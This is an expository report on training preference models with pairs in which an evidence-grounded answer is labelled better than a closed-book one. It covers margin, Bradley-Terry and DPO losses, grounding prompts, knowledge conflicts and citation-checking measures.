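# Grounded open-book answers as preferred examples for training preference models

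## Preference models and the two kinds of answer

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then adjust it so that its answers come closer to what people want. Much of the second stage uses comparisons between answers. A *preference pair* consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as better. The better answer is called preferred (or positive), and the other is called rejected (or negative). A *preference model*, often called a reward model, learns from many such pairs to give better answers higher scores.

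To create preference pairs, people can read two answers to a question and choose the better one, which takes time and money. Alternatively, a language model can answer the question once with relevant documents in its prompt and once without. The answer written with the documents then counts as the better one, although nobody has compared the two. The result depends on whether that answer really is better, and on what a preference model learns from thousands of such pairs.

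### What goes in and what comes out

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, the Microsoft Research paper that set out this method, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) join the question and answer into one text, run it through a transformer (the network design behind current language models) and read a single score off the final layer. The model can also take *evidence passages*, the retrieved or supplied texts that an answer should rest on, so the same answer can get one score by itself and another with its sources. The score comes with no explanation, so a low one doesn't show which sentence was weak. The smallest of these models has about 220 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, because the researchers expected that spotting a flaw in an answer would take less capacity than writing a good one.

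The simplest use of a preference model is to rank answers: a language model writes several, the preference model scores each, and the user sees the top one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did this with an OpenAI system that browsed the web, after people had compared pairs of its answers with their references. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to the same model's single answer 68% of the time. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had people rate pairs of answers from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quotes its sources word for word. They used the preference model's score both to rank answers and to decide when to abstain. When GopherCite declined roughly the lowest-scoring third of a set of factual questions, the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported rose from 80% to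 90%.

The score can also steer training. The *answering model* is the language model that writes answers for users, as distinct from the preference model that scores them. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out before proposing a replacement, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the answering model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

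Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer that the answering model $\pi_\theta$ writes to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the preference model's score. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the answering model from before this training, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The second term is needed because a preference model is accurate only on answers somewhat like those it learned from. Without the term, training can push the answering model toward strange answers that happen to score well. Nakano and colleagues gained less from reinforcement learning than from ranking (raters chose the retrained model's answers 58% of the time), and they suggest that one reason may be that reinforcement learning easily over-optimizes a preference model's score.

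### From pairs to a training signal

Nobody tells a preference model what number an answer deserves. A pair supplies only the order, and a loss function turns the order into a quantity for training to reduce. Rosset and colleagues use the margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\big)$$

Here $f$ is the preference model, $x^+$ is the question joined to the preferred answer, and $x^-$ is the question joined to the rejected one. $\lambda$ is the *margin*, the score difference required in training between the two answers. It can be the same for every pair, or larger for pairs with a clearer winner.

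In a hypothetical example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.9. The order is right, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the margin, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. When they reach 1.5 and 0.8, the gap is 0.7 and the expression inside the brackets is −0.2, so the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. If the initial scores had been swapped, the gap would have been −0.3 and the loss 0.8.

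The Bradley-Terry loss is a popular alternative, and it starts from a probability. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a judge picks the winner as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that chance:

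$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The score $r$ has the same role as $f$ above, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap of 0.3 now corresponds to a 57% chance that the preferred answer wins, with a loss of 0.55. A gap of 0.7 corresponds to 67%, with a loss of 0.40. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly.

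Both losses depend only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one question changes neither loss. Training on pairs therefore teaches the model to rank answers within a question but does little to make scores comparable across questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single score cutoff for "I don't know". Menick and colleagues also trained their preference model to predict whether a single answer was plausible and supported, which probably helped to keep its scores on a consistent scale. Neither loss tests whether the preference label is correct, so swapping the two answers in a pair makes training push their scores in the opposite direction.

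A third loss does without the preference model. Training a reliable one is hard, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and a poor one can badly affect the training that relies on it. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the answering model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement learning objective above, whose best solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the score gives

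$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the best answering model for that score and $Z(x)$ the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ is expensive, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss and the score disappears:

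$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction divides an answer's current probability under the answering model by its probability at the start. If training begins from the reference model, both logarithms are zero at first and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1. The expression in brackets is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, the same gap as in the earlier example, so the loss is again 0.55. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the pairs that the model currently orders most wrongly get the most weight.

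*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages. But when no person has compared the answers in a pair, a wrong label directly trains the model that users talk to, and there is no separate scorer that someone could test first.

### Open book and closed book

The two answers in each pair differ in what the language model had in its prompt. The model writes a *closed-book answer* from what it learned in training, without evidence passages, and an *open-book answer* with evidence passages in its prompt. *Writing your own book* (Kokaia, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual trade-off: closed-book answering is faster and cheaper but is limited to the knowledge in the model's weights, which may be incomplete or out of date, while open-book answering suits questions that need recent or specialised knowledge.

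Their experiment also shows why the source of the "book" matters. They had a small model produce many varied answers to each of 1,475 general questions, then gave it those combined answers as context, with no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 judged the answer written with this context more informative on 53% of the questions and the answer written without it more informative on 8%. For accuracy, the figures were 31% and 13%, with the rest about equal. These figures are rough, because the error bars are wide and the judge is another language model, but they suggest that some of the apparent advantage of an open-book answer may come from having more text to work with. The method also carried mistakes from the self-made context into the answers. For example, one answer has Martin Luther King Jr. reaching the age of 50, but he died at 39. From here on, an open-book answer means one written with passages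 from outside the model.

### Grounded is not the same as true

*Groundedness* is the degree to which the supplied or cited evidence supports an answer's claims. *Truthfulness* is the degree to which those claims are true, regardless of the evidence. Suppose someone asks whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. If the supplied passage is a travel brochure claiming that the wall is visible from there, the answer "yes" is perfectly grounded but false. If the passage gives only the wall's length and construction dates, the answer "no" is true but ungrounded.

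When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though not as true. Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. The underlying language model scored about the same, 21%, without any evidence. The researchers think the problem goes beyond careless rating, because if no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote in support of a true answer.

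WebGPT did better on the same benchmark. Its answers were both true and informative 54% of the time, more often than those of the GPT-3 models it was built on. The two results are hard to compare because the base models and rating procedures differ. One plausible reason for the gap is that Nakano and colleagues told their raters to weigh how trustworthy a source was, whereas GopherCite used whatever Google Search returned.

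Raters still have good reason to ask whether an answer's sources support it. Checking a claim against a given text is a bounded task that two people can do by the same procedure, while checking whether an arbitrary claim is true can require expertise and hours of reading. Nakano and colleagues did not require their raters to do independent research, but they warn that judging by support rewards a system for picking whichever references look most convincing.

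Rosset and colleagues give "grounded" a broader meaning. Their guidelines say a grounded answer is "at a minimum, truthful" and also draws on reliable sources. Putting passages in a prompt does not guarantee such an answer, so this report keeps "grounded" and "open-book" as separate terms.

### Why build pairs at all

Vote counts on question-and-answer forums are the easiest large source of preferences to collect. A *community answer* is one that a user of a site such as Stack Exchange or Reddit wrote and other users voted on. Rosset and colleagues took 905,000 Stack Exchange questions with about 3.4 answers each, enough to form hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. But the votes are noisy. People upvote for many reasons, an answer's position on the page affects its total, and popular answers attract more votes. Community answers are also written by people, so a preference model trained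 only on them gets no examples of machine-written text. The model that the researchers trained on upvotes alone gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly.

Asking people to compare machine-written answers avoids that problem but takes many hours of work. For WebGPT, raters read both answers with their references, judged how trustworthy the references were, marked the support for individual claims, and then gave an overall verdict, though most of the intermediate steps were usually optional. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the roughly 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. Most raters held a university degree, but two raters still agreed only 73% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the preference model's accuracy by about 1.8%. GopherCite used 33,242 rated pairs.

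Rosset and colleagues instead wrote down what a good long answer needs and built pairs of answers to match. They name five principles (usefulness, relevance, groundedness, truthfulness and thoroughness) and turn each into a rule for building pairs, which they call an axiom. For usefulness, the answer with more forum upvotes still wins. For relevance, an answer to the question beats an answer to a neighbouring question. For truthfulness, a language model rewrites a good answer with believable errors, and this *corrupted answer* loses to the original. For thoroughness, a merger of the two most upvoted answers beats the answers with fewer votes. For groundedness, the principle at issue here, an open-book answer written under a prompt that asks for proper use of the passages beats a closed-book answer to the same question. Under a companion rule, an answer from relevant passages beats one from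 irrelevant passages.

A pair of this sort has a *label by construction*, meaning that the preference follows from how the two answers were produced and no judge compares them. Producing such labels takes almost nothing beyond computing time. The weakness is that the rule controls what goes into the prompt, while the preference model receives only the resulting texts, which can differ in many ways at once. A *style cue* is a feature such as length, layout or citation marks that separates preferred from rejected answers without making them better. If every open-book answer in the training set contained bracketed citation numbers and no closed-book answer did, a preference model could reduce the margin loss to zero by detecting brackets.

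## How the grounded answer is generated

The prompt for an open-book answer produces its citation marks and many other differences from a closed-book answer. The procedure around that prompt has only a few steps.

### From a question to a finished answer

Rosset and colleagues took questions from Stack Exchange posts with at least two answers, one of which had at least 30% more upvotes than another. They used about 35,000 of these questions to generate open-book and closed-book answers. For each grounded answer, they sent the question to Bing's search interface without rewording it. They then inserted the returned passages and the question into a prompt template, above the instructions and a final heading, "Grounded Answer". ChatGPT wrote its answer after that heading.

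The instructions tell ChatGPT to finish with a row of equals signs, so that a script can remove anything after it, such as an offer of further help. If the row itself remained only in the open-book answers, it would become a style cue.

For the closed-book answer, ChatGPT gets the question and guidelines that mirror the five principles, so the two answers differ in their instructions as well as their evidence. Rosset and colleagues don't report how many passages went into each open-book prompt. Their preference model accepts at most 2,048 tokens (word pieces), perhaps 1,500 words, for the question, evidence and answer combined, so it has no room for long passages.

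The choice of question probably matters more than any of these details. When people compared 556 of the resulting pairs, they preferred the open-book answer only 57.4% of the time. The researchers found that ChatGPT often had enough information in its weights to answer well without the Bing results, so an open-book answer can be mostly a closed-book answer with citations added. They suspect that Stack Exchange questions seldom need outside evidence, or that ChatGPT had already trained on them.

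### What each clause of the prompt does

The instructions are about a hundred words long and begin with a request for a useful, thorough, well-structured and concise answer. Usefulness and thoroughness are also two of the principles in the guidelines for human raters, so the instructions cover part of the standard that the raters later apply. The answer must cite "salient information" from the passages, which discourages ChatGPT from summarizing each passage in turn. This helps because search results usually contain a lot of irrelevant material.

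The prompt's next clause requires facts, analysis, events, names, figures, dates or other verifiable information. This clause probably changes the text the most. Rosset and colleagues found that open-book answers contain more factual statements, so they chose them as the answers to corrupt. But the clause doesn't require the facts to come from the passages. If the passages lack a date, ChatGPT can supply one from memory, and a wrong date looks as credible as a right one. It is also a little worrying that the stated purpose of including facts is for the answer "to be convincing".

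ChatGPT should then ground its answer in the passages, but avoid those that are irrelevant or "do not support key points in your answer". Search results are noisy, so the model needs to be able to skip some passages. Read literally, though, the second condition also allows it to settle on an answer and leave out passages that disagree. The instructions don't require it to mention that sources conflict.

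Citations go in parentheses, as in "(Passage 4)" or "(Passage 4, 5)", and without dashes, presumably so that software can match every number to a passage. They are optional, because the clause opens with "If you choose to use them". The prompt also doesn't forbid ChatGPT from using its own knowledge, so a sentence without a citation may rest on a passage it didn't cite or on something it learned in training, and the text alone doesn't show which.

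### The seven-day workweek

Rosset and colleagues print one question together with both of its answers. Someone on Stack Exchange's forum about working life wanted to know whether a seven-day workweek hurts productivity. Without passages, ChatGPT wrote 90 words. According to this answer, research is limited, people generally believe that long hours without rest lead to burnout and lower productivity, the same is likely true in the visual effects industry, and more research is needed. It includes no statistic, no date and no named study, so a reader has nothing to look up. (Both answers mention visual effects, which the printed question does not, so ChatGPT probably saw more of the post than its title.)

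Given passages, ChatGPT wrote about 165 words and cited six sources. The answer mentions a 2014 Stanford study in which productivity plummets beyond 50 hours a week. It also includes a World Health Organization finding that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who work 35 to 40. It concludes that a seven-day week with a lot of overtime may make people less productive and may harm their mental health, with the caveat that no study turned up on seven-day weeks specifically.

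The prompt's effect shows in the names, figures and citations. The admission about missing studies is arguably the most useful sentence in either answer. But the open-book answer also has faults. It opens with an uncited claim that studies on the issue only compare four-day with five-day weeks or 40-hour with 35-hour weeks, and the next sentence describes a study that does neither. It introduces the health finding with "However", but strokes are not evidence against a fall in productivity. The last sentence cites a source for calling the seven-day workweek one of many flexible working arrangements that companies have rolled out. It's hard to imagine a reliable source that supports this, and my best guess is that the cited passage is about flexible work in general.

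A rater could still reasonably prefer this answer. But the whole answer is labeled as preferred because of how the pair was built, so training rewards the muddled sentences along with the Stanford study.

### Drafting first and searching afterwards

Judging by the answer, Bing found nothing on seven-day weeks. A single query copied from the question is a weak way to search, and Rosset and colleagues also tried a longer procedure called "Plan & Search". GPT-4 first drafts an answer without searching. It then lists several search queries to find support for the draft's claims, concrete examples or other ways to tie the answer to the real world. Bing runs the queries, and GPT-4 rewrites the draft with facts, dates, perspectives and examples from the results. They instruct GPT-4 to make the new version more grounded, truthful and convincing than the draft.

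Several queries can cover parts of a question that one query misses. For the workweek question, a draft that mentions burnout might lead to one search on burnout and another on output per hour. However, basing the queries on the draft has a weakness. If the draft contains a false claim, a query meant to support it will tend to find pages that repeat it, and the prompt includes no instruction to write queries that could prove the draft wrong.

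The researchers used this variant to test preference models, not train them. They ran it on 500 hand-picked questions that call for outside evidence and some analysis, such as how poverty relates to soil erosion in developing countries. Raters preferred GPT-4's ordinary closed-book answer to its Plan & Search answer 74.4% of the time. At least one rater flagged irrelevant material in 23.6% of the Plan & Search answers, compared with 6.0% of the closed-book ones. For inaccuracy, the figures were 8.4% and 2.4%. Always labelling the open-book answer as better would have been wrong for about three-quarters of these pairs.

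Searching did help Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model, whose search-assisted answer raters preferred 59.5% of the time. Its procedure differed in that a preference model helped select the evidence. Still, the two results fit the idea that retrieved text helps most when the model knows little, and that a strong model can lose more in clarity and focus than it gains in facts.

### The strict prompt produced the negatives

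Rosset and colleagues used the permissive prompt, which did not restrict the model to the passages, to generate the preferred grounded answers for both the open-book rule and the rule that relevant evidence beats irrelevant evidence. They also wrote a stricter prompt that tells ChatGPT to use only information stated in the passages, even where its own knowledge seems better. They combined this prompt with poor passages to generate the rejected answers for the relevant-evidence rule.

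The ban on answering from memory makes the quality of the answer depend on the quality of the passages. Without it, ChatGPT could ignore bad passages and answer from memory, and the supposedly bad answer might be quite good.

As printed, the two prompts differ in more than the evidence and the ban, which the researchers describe as the only differences. The strict prompt also omits the request for a useful, thorough and well-structured answer, the demand for facts and dates, and the advice to avoid irrelevant passages. So the model writes the preferred answer with better passages, free use of memory and fuller instructions. People preferred it in 89% of 200 pairs, far above the 57.4% for open-book against closed-book, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the advantage comes from the evidence.

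The strict prompt does help by calling for citations in the same format, which makes citation marks less likely to become a style cue in these pairs.

### Strict against permissive

Prompts that forbid outside knowledge are common. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* offers one for "a strictly grounded assistant limited to the information provided". The model must rely only on facts that the context mentions directly. It may not use its own knowledge or common sense, and may not assume or infer anything.

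OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) gives a strict and a permissive wording for telling a model how to use supplied documents. The strict wording restricts the model to the documents and requires it to reply that it doesn't have the information needed if they lack the answer. The permissive one has the model use the documents by default but lets it add some of its own knowledge when the question requires it. The guide also recommends placing instructions both before and after a long context, or before it if they appear only once. Rosset and colleagues put theirs after the passages, though their prompts were short by 2025 standards.

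A strict prompt makes claims traceable. Every claim should have a supporting passage, so a claim without one is an error. Under a permissive prompt, an unsupported claim may be a correct fact the model learned in training or something it made up.

A strict prompt makes answers less complete. In the workweek example, no passage examined seven-day weeks, and going from 50-hour weeks to seven-day weeks requires an inference. A model following Google's wording would therefore report the Stanford and World Health Organization findings without answering the question. The permissive prompt at least gave the reader a cautious conclusion.

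A strict grounding instruction lowers scores more when the passages contain less information. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested the extreme case by replacing the supplied facts with a line stating that no facts were available. On F1, which measures agreement with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, six models scored 0.299 under a permissive prompt and 0.035 under a strict one. The strict score was lower because the models followed the instruction and didn't use their own knowledge. A second strict wording reduced the score to 0.019. The researchers caution that the empty context is an experimental condition, so these figures don't measure how much strictness lowers scores when retrieval works.

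Thin passages can also make preference labels wrong. A strict open-book answer may be so incomplete that the closed-book answer is better, even though the open-book answer is labeled as preferred. A permissive open-book answer should lose less often, because it can draw on the passages as well as everything available to the closed-book answer. But allowing the use of memory also weakens the reason for the label, because a preference model learns little about evidence from a pair in which most of the winning answer's quality comes from memory.

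### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

Strict and permissive prompts differ most in a *knowledge conflict*, where the context of a factual question contradicts what the model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a context stating that the capital of France is London. Earlier research found that models often answered with the memorised fact. Google Cloud still warns that Gemini 3 may revert to its training data when a context contradicts reality, for instance by claiming that crabs are fictional. It advises developers to tell the model that the context is the only source of truth.

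Recent tests show how much the wording of the instructions matters. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) collected 3,629 questions about news events and had a language model write three passages for each: one that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer, and one that leaves the question open. They first asked the tested models each question without a passage, to find out which answers the models already had. Then they presented the same passages under different instructions.

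A false passage in the prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly by itself. The baseline instruction was to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge, and to give the answer the model believed correct if the two conflicted. With this instruction, GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer on 33% of these questions, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on 22%. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 63% to 74%.

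Under a second instruction, "Verify", the model must first check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and then either use it as the primary basis for the answer or decline. With this instruction, the share of false answers on the same questions rose to about 70% for GPT-5.1 and 82% for o4-mini. One question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. Given a passage naming Julian Castro, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the baseline instruction but answered Castro under "Verify".

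The careful instruction also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy when the passage was true, from 92.3% to 62.5% across all the questions about events from before its training ended. Nearly all the lost answers became refusals. With this instruction, the model accepted false passages that were coherent and rejected true ones that seemed insufficient. Someone who wants reliable open-book answers could easily write a similar instruction and assume that it helps.

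Lai and Huang compared the widest range of wordings. They used 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. The table shows how often o4-mini repeated the false answer from the passage.

| Wording | Instruction, in short | False answer repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Passage-first | Prefer the passage in a conflict; use own knowledge if it falls short | 97.3% |
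| Context only | Use the passage alone, or decline | 96.6% |
| Verify | Check the passage, then answer mainly from it or decline | 95.6% |
| CoT-Extended | Evaluate the passage in steps, then choose a source | 93.0% |
| Brief | Check the passage; use own knowledge if it fails | 89.5% |
| Knowledge-Anchor | Answer from own knowledge first and keep that answer in a conflict | 84.1% |
| Baseline | Use both; give the answer believed correct | 82.3% |
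| Adversarial-Aware | The passage may mislead; own knowledge takes precedence | 75.2% |
| Soft | Weigh both; prefer own knowledge if the passage seems wrong | 69.0% |

The top two rows matter most for writing open-book prompts. The passage-first wording lets the model fill gaps from memory, yet o4-mini followed the passage as closely with it as with an outright ban on outside knowledge. A prompt may therefore not need such a ban if it specifies which source to follow when the two conflict, and it would keep much of the completeness of a permissive prompt. The evidence is thin, however. Without a passage, o4-mini could answer only about one in ten questions on post-cutoff events, so it usually had little knowledge that conflicted with the false passage, and Lai and Huang didn't try the passage-first wording on older events. The wordings also differ in several respects at once, a language model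 judged the answers, and all the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

If the aim is truth, the results favour the opposite priority. On older events the models already knew about, the Adversarial-Aware wording cut the share of false answers to 13% for GPT-5.1 and 14% for o4-mini. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain from a similar change in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with errors inserted into the accompanying passages, and it answered 63.0% correctly under an ordinary prompt. When they told it to use the context but override it where it conflicts with established facts, accuracy rose to 73.5%. Almost all of the gain came from swapped names and logical contradictions. With altered dates, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 70.0%, perhaps because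 a wrong year is less noticeable than a wrong person. Accuracy reached 78.1% with a longer procedure in which the model writes out the passage's answer and its own answer before resolving the conflict.

The permissive prompt of Rosset and colleagues has no rule for conflicts between the passage and the model's own knowledge, so the outcome depends on which model writes the answer. A model that behaves like GPT-4.1 mini will mostly repeat the passage's error and cite the passage. One that behaves like o4-mini will more often give the right answer, possibly while citing a passage that contradicts it. Both answers would count as preferred. The strict prompt requires the model to follow the passage, but Rosset and colleagues used it only to generate negatives.

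Training can also make a model rely more on the passages it is given. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, point out that ordinary training examples with true passages can reward a model for recalling a fact without reading the passage. They had a large model write passages supporting wrong answers to trivia questions, such as a text that credits Judy Blume with novels by Shirley Conran, and trained smaller models on 19,327 such examples. A model with three billion parameters then averaged 65.7 F1 (out of 100) on six other question sets, compared with 62.4 after training on roughly four times as many true examples. A model trained this way would follow its passages closely when writing open-book answers, but presumably would also repeat any errors in the search results.

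When a model reasons at length before answering, material from outside the source can also enter through its reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models news articles with questions about them. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a language-model judge found that the article supported 67.4% of the final answers, but only 6% of the reasoning texts had no unsupported sentences. Even when counting only the steps that mattered most to the answer, just 39% of the texts had none. A preference pair contains only the final answer, so the the preferred example can be well supported by the source even if the model didn't derive it from the source.

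## Checking that the answer relies on its evidence

A language model that is given passages and asked to use them may still write from memory. Checking this requires comparing the finished answer with the passages. Rosset and colleagues had people choose between answer types, but they report no claim-by-claim check that the passages support the preferred answers. Their rating guidelines list "The cited sources actually support the claim" as one mark of a grounded answer, but the raters judged whole answers, and a person can reasonably prefer an answer with eight useful sentences even if it also has two invented ones.

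### From an answer to a verdict

The check starts by splitting the answer into claims. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits at sentence boundaries, because a sentence usually makes one coherent statement and is short enough to verify. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break the answer into smaller claims. The difference matters when a sentence contains several facts. The World Health Organization sentence in the workweek answer contains a figure for strokes, a figure for heart disease and two ranges of hours, all under one citation. If the passage confirms only the stroke figure, any single verdict on the sentence is partly wrong.

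The next step is to match each claim with the passages it cites. If a claim has no citation, the checker can count it as a failure, which measures how well the model cites, or search all the supplied passages for support, which measures groundedness. The prompt that Rosset and colleagues used made citations optional, so searching all the passages would be fairer to the answers it produced.

Then a model tests whether the passage supports the claim. This can be an entailment model (a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another) or a judge model (a general language model with instructions for the task). Xie and colleagues use three labels for whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The last two both count as failures but need different repairs.

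These tests are unreliable. Xie and colleagues compared checkers on ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4 reached 75.3% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. Their own checker, with only eight billion parameters, reached 74.7%. On one of the datasets, no checker exceeded 61%. Checkers are known to struggle with claims that a document only partly supports. Some public training data labels such claims as factual, and Xie and colleagues suspect that this teaches checkers to be too lenient.

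Errors of this size add up over a long answer. If a checker judges each claim correctly 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims passes all ten checks only about 6% of the time. A rule that drops every answer with a flagged claim would therefore discard nearly all fully supported answers of that length. Two more practical options are to set a minimum share of supported claims, or to write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest share.

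The final step is to keep, repair or drop the answer. Xie and colleagues repair it. When a claim fails, they ask the model that wrote it whether the claim is factual, without showing it any documents. If the model replies "unknown", they have it delete the claim; otherwise, they have it write a correction. They do this because training a model to state facts it has barely learned may encourage it to make things up. That makes sense for a model that will answer from memory, but the rule would be a mistake for open-book positives, because the passages are there to supply facts the model hasn't learned.

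Judging whole answers takes less work than checking each claim. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to compare two answers on hallucination, completeness, wordiness and, for web questions, attribution to the source, and took the majority of three judgments. In a sample, these verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81% of the time, and 77% on the web questions. But a comparison only shows which answer is better, so if both contain made-up claims, the one with fewer still becomes the preferred example.

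### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarize the results for an answer with citations. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their cited passages support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they follow. Suppose an answer has $n$ claims $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and $C_i$ is the set of passages that claim $s_i$ cites. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_i \text{ supports } s_i\,\big]$$

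$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c\in C_i}\mathbf{1}\big[\,c \text{ supports } s_i\,\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|C_i|}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and an empty $C_i$ supports nothing. Recall tests all of a claim's passages together, while precision tests each passage separately. (Some versions of precision also give credit to two passages that support a claim only in combination.)

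In an invented example, someone asks why a town closed its ferry. Passage 1 gives passenger numbers, Passage 2 reports the opening of a road bridge, and Passage 3 announces the last crossing. The answer makes four claims.

| Claim | Passage cited | Passage that supports it | Counts for recall | Counts for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger numbers fell by two-thirds in ten years | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
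| A road bridge opened upstream in 2012 | 3 | 2 | No | No |
| The engine needed expensive repairs | None | None | No | No citation to count |
| The last crossing was in March 2020 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four claims have a cited passage that supports them, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations are correct, so precision is 67%. Li and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1, which is 57% here. If the checker ignores the citations and searches all three passages, it finds support for three of the four claims, or 75%. The gap between 75% and 50% is entirely due to the wrong citation on the bridge.

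Either measure alone is easy to game. If the model cited all three passages after every claim, recall would rise to 75%, but only three of the twelve citations would be correct, so precision would drop to 25%. If it cited a passage only for its safest claim, precision would be 100% but recall would be 25%.

### What the check catches and what it misses

The claim about the engine repairs is the easiest failure to catch because no passage supports it. If the checker's verdict is right, the claim fails with or without a citation.

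A claim is harder to catch when the model wrote it from memory and added a citation afterward. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization and gives the example of a question about the capital of Germany, which the model can answer from memory. The model may then correctly cite a document that supports the answer, or wrongly cite one that only mentions the city. A support check catches the wrong citation but passes the correct one, although the answer came from the model's weights in both cases. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document.

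Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by changing the passages. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question with five passages and had it end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage that sentence hadn't cited, and ran the prompt again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

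The citation followed the copied words for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. These agents showed no improvement, although the test could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because such training doesn't reward citing the right passage.

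Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the test. Once the copied words are in the cartoon summary, that passage does contain part of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check the flagged cases by hand. The result shows that the model sometimes picks a citation by matching words, but it doesn't establish how many answers came from memory.

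If a model writes a claim without using the passage and adds a correct citation afterwards, the answer probably does little harm as a training example for a preference model. A true claim followed by a passage that supports it is a good example wherever the claim came from, though it teaches little about using evidence. A developer could test the claim's source by deleting the cited passage and generating the answer again. If the claim stays and no other passage supports it, it probably came from the model's training.

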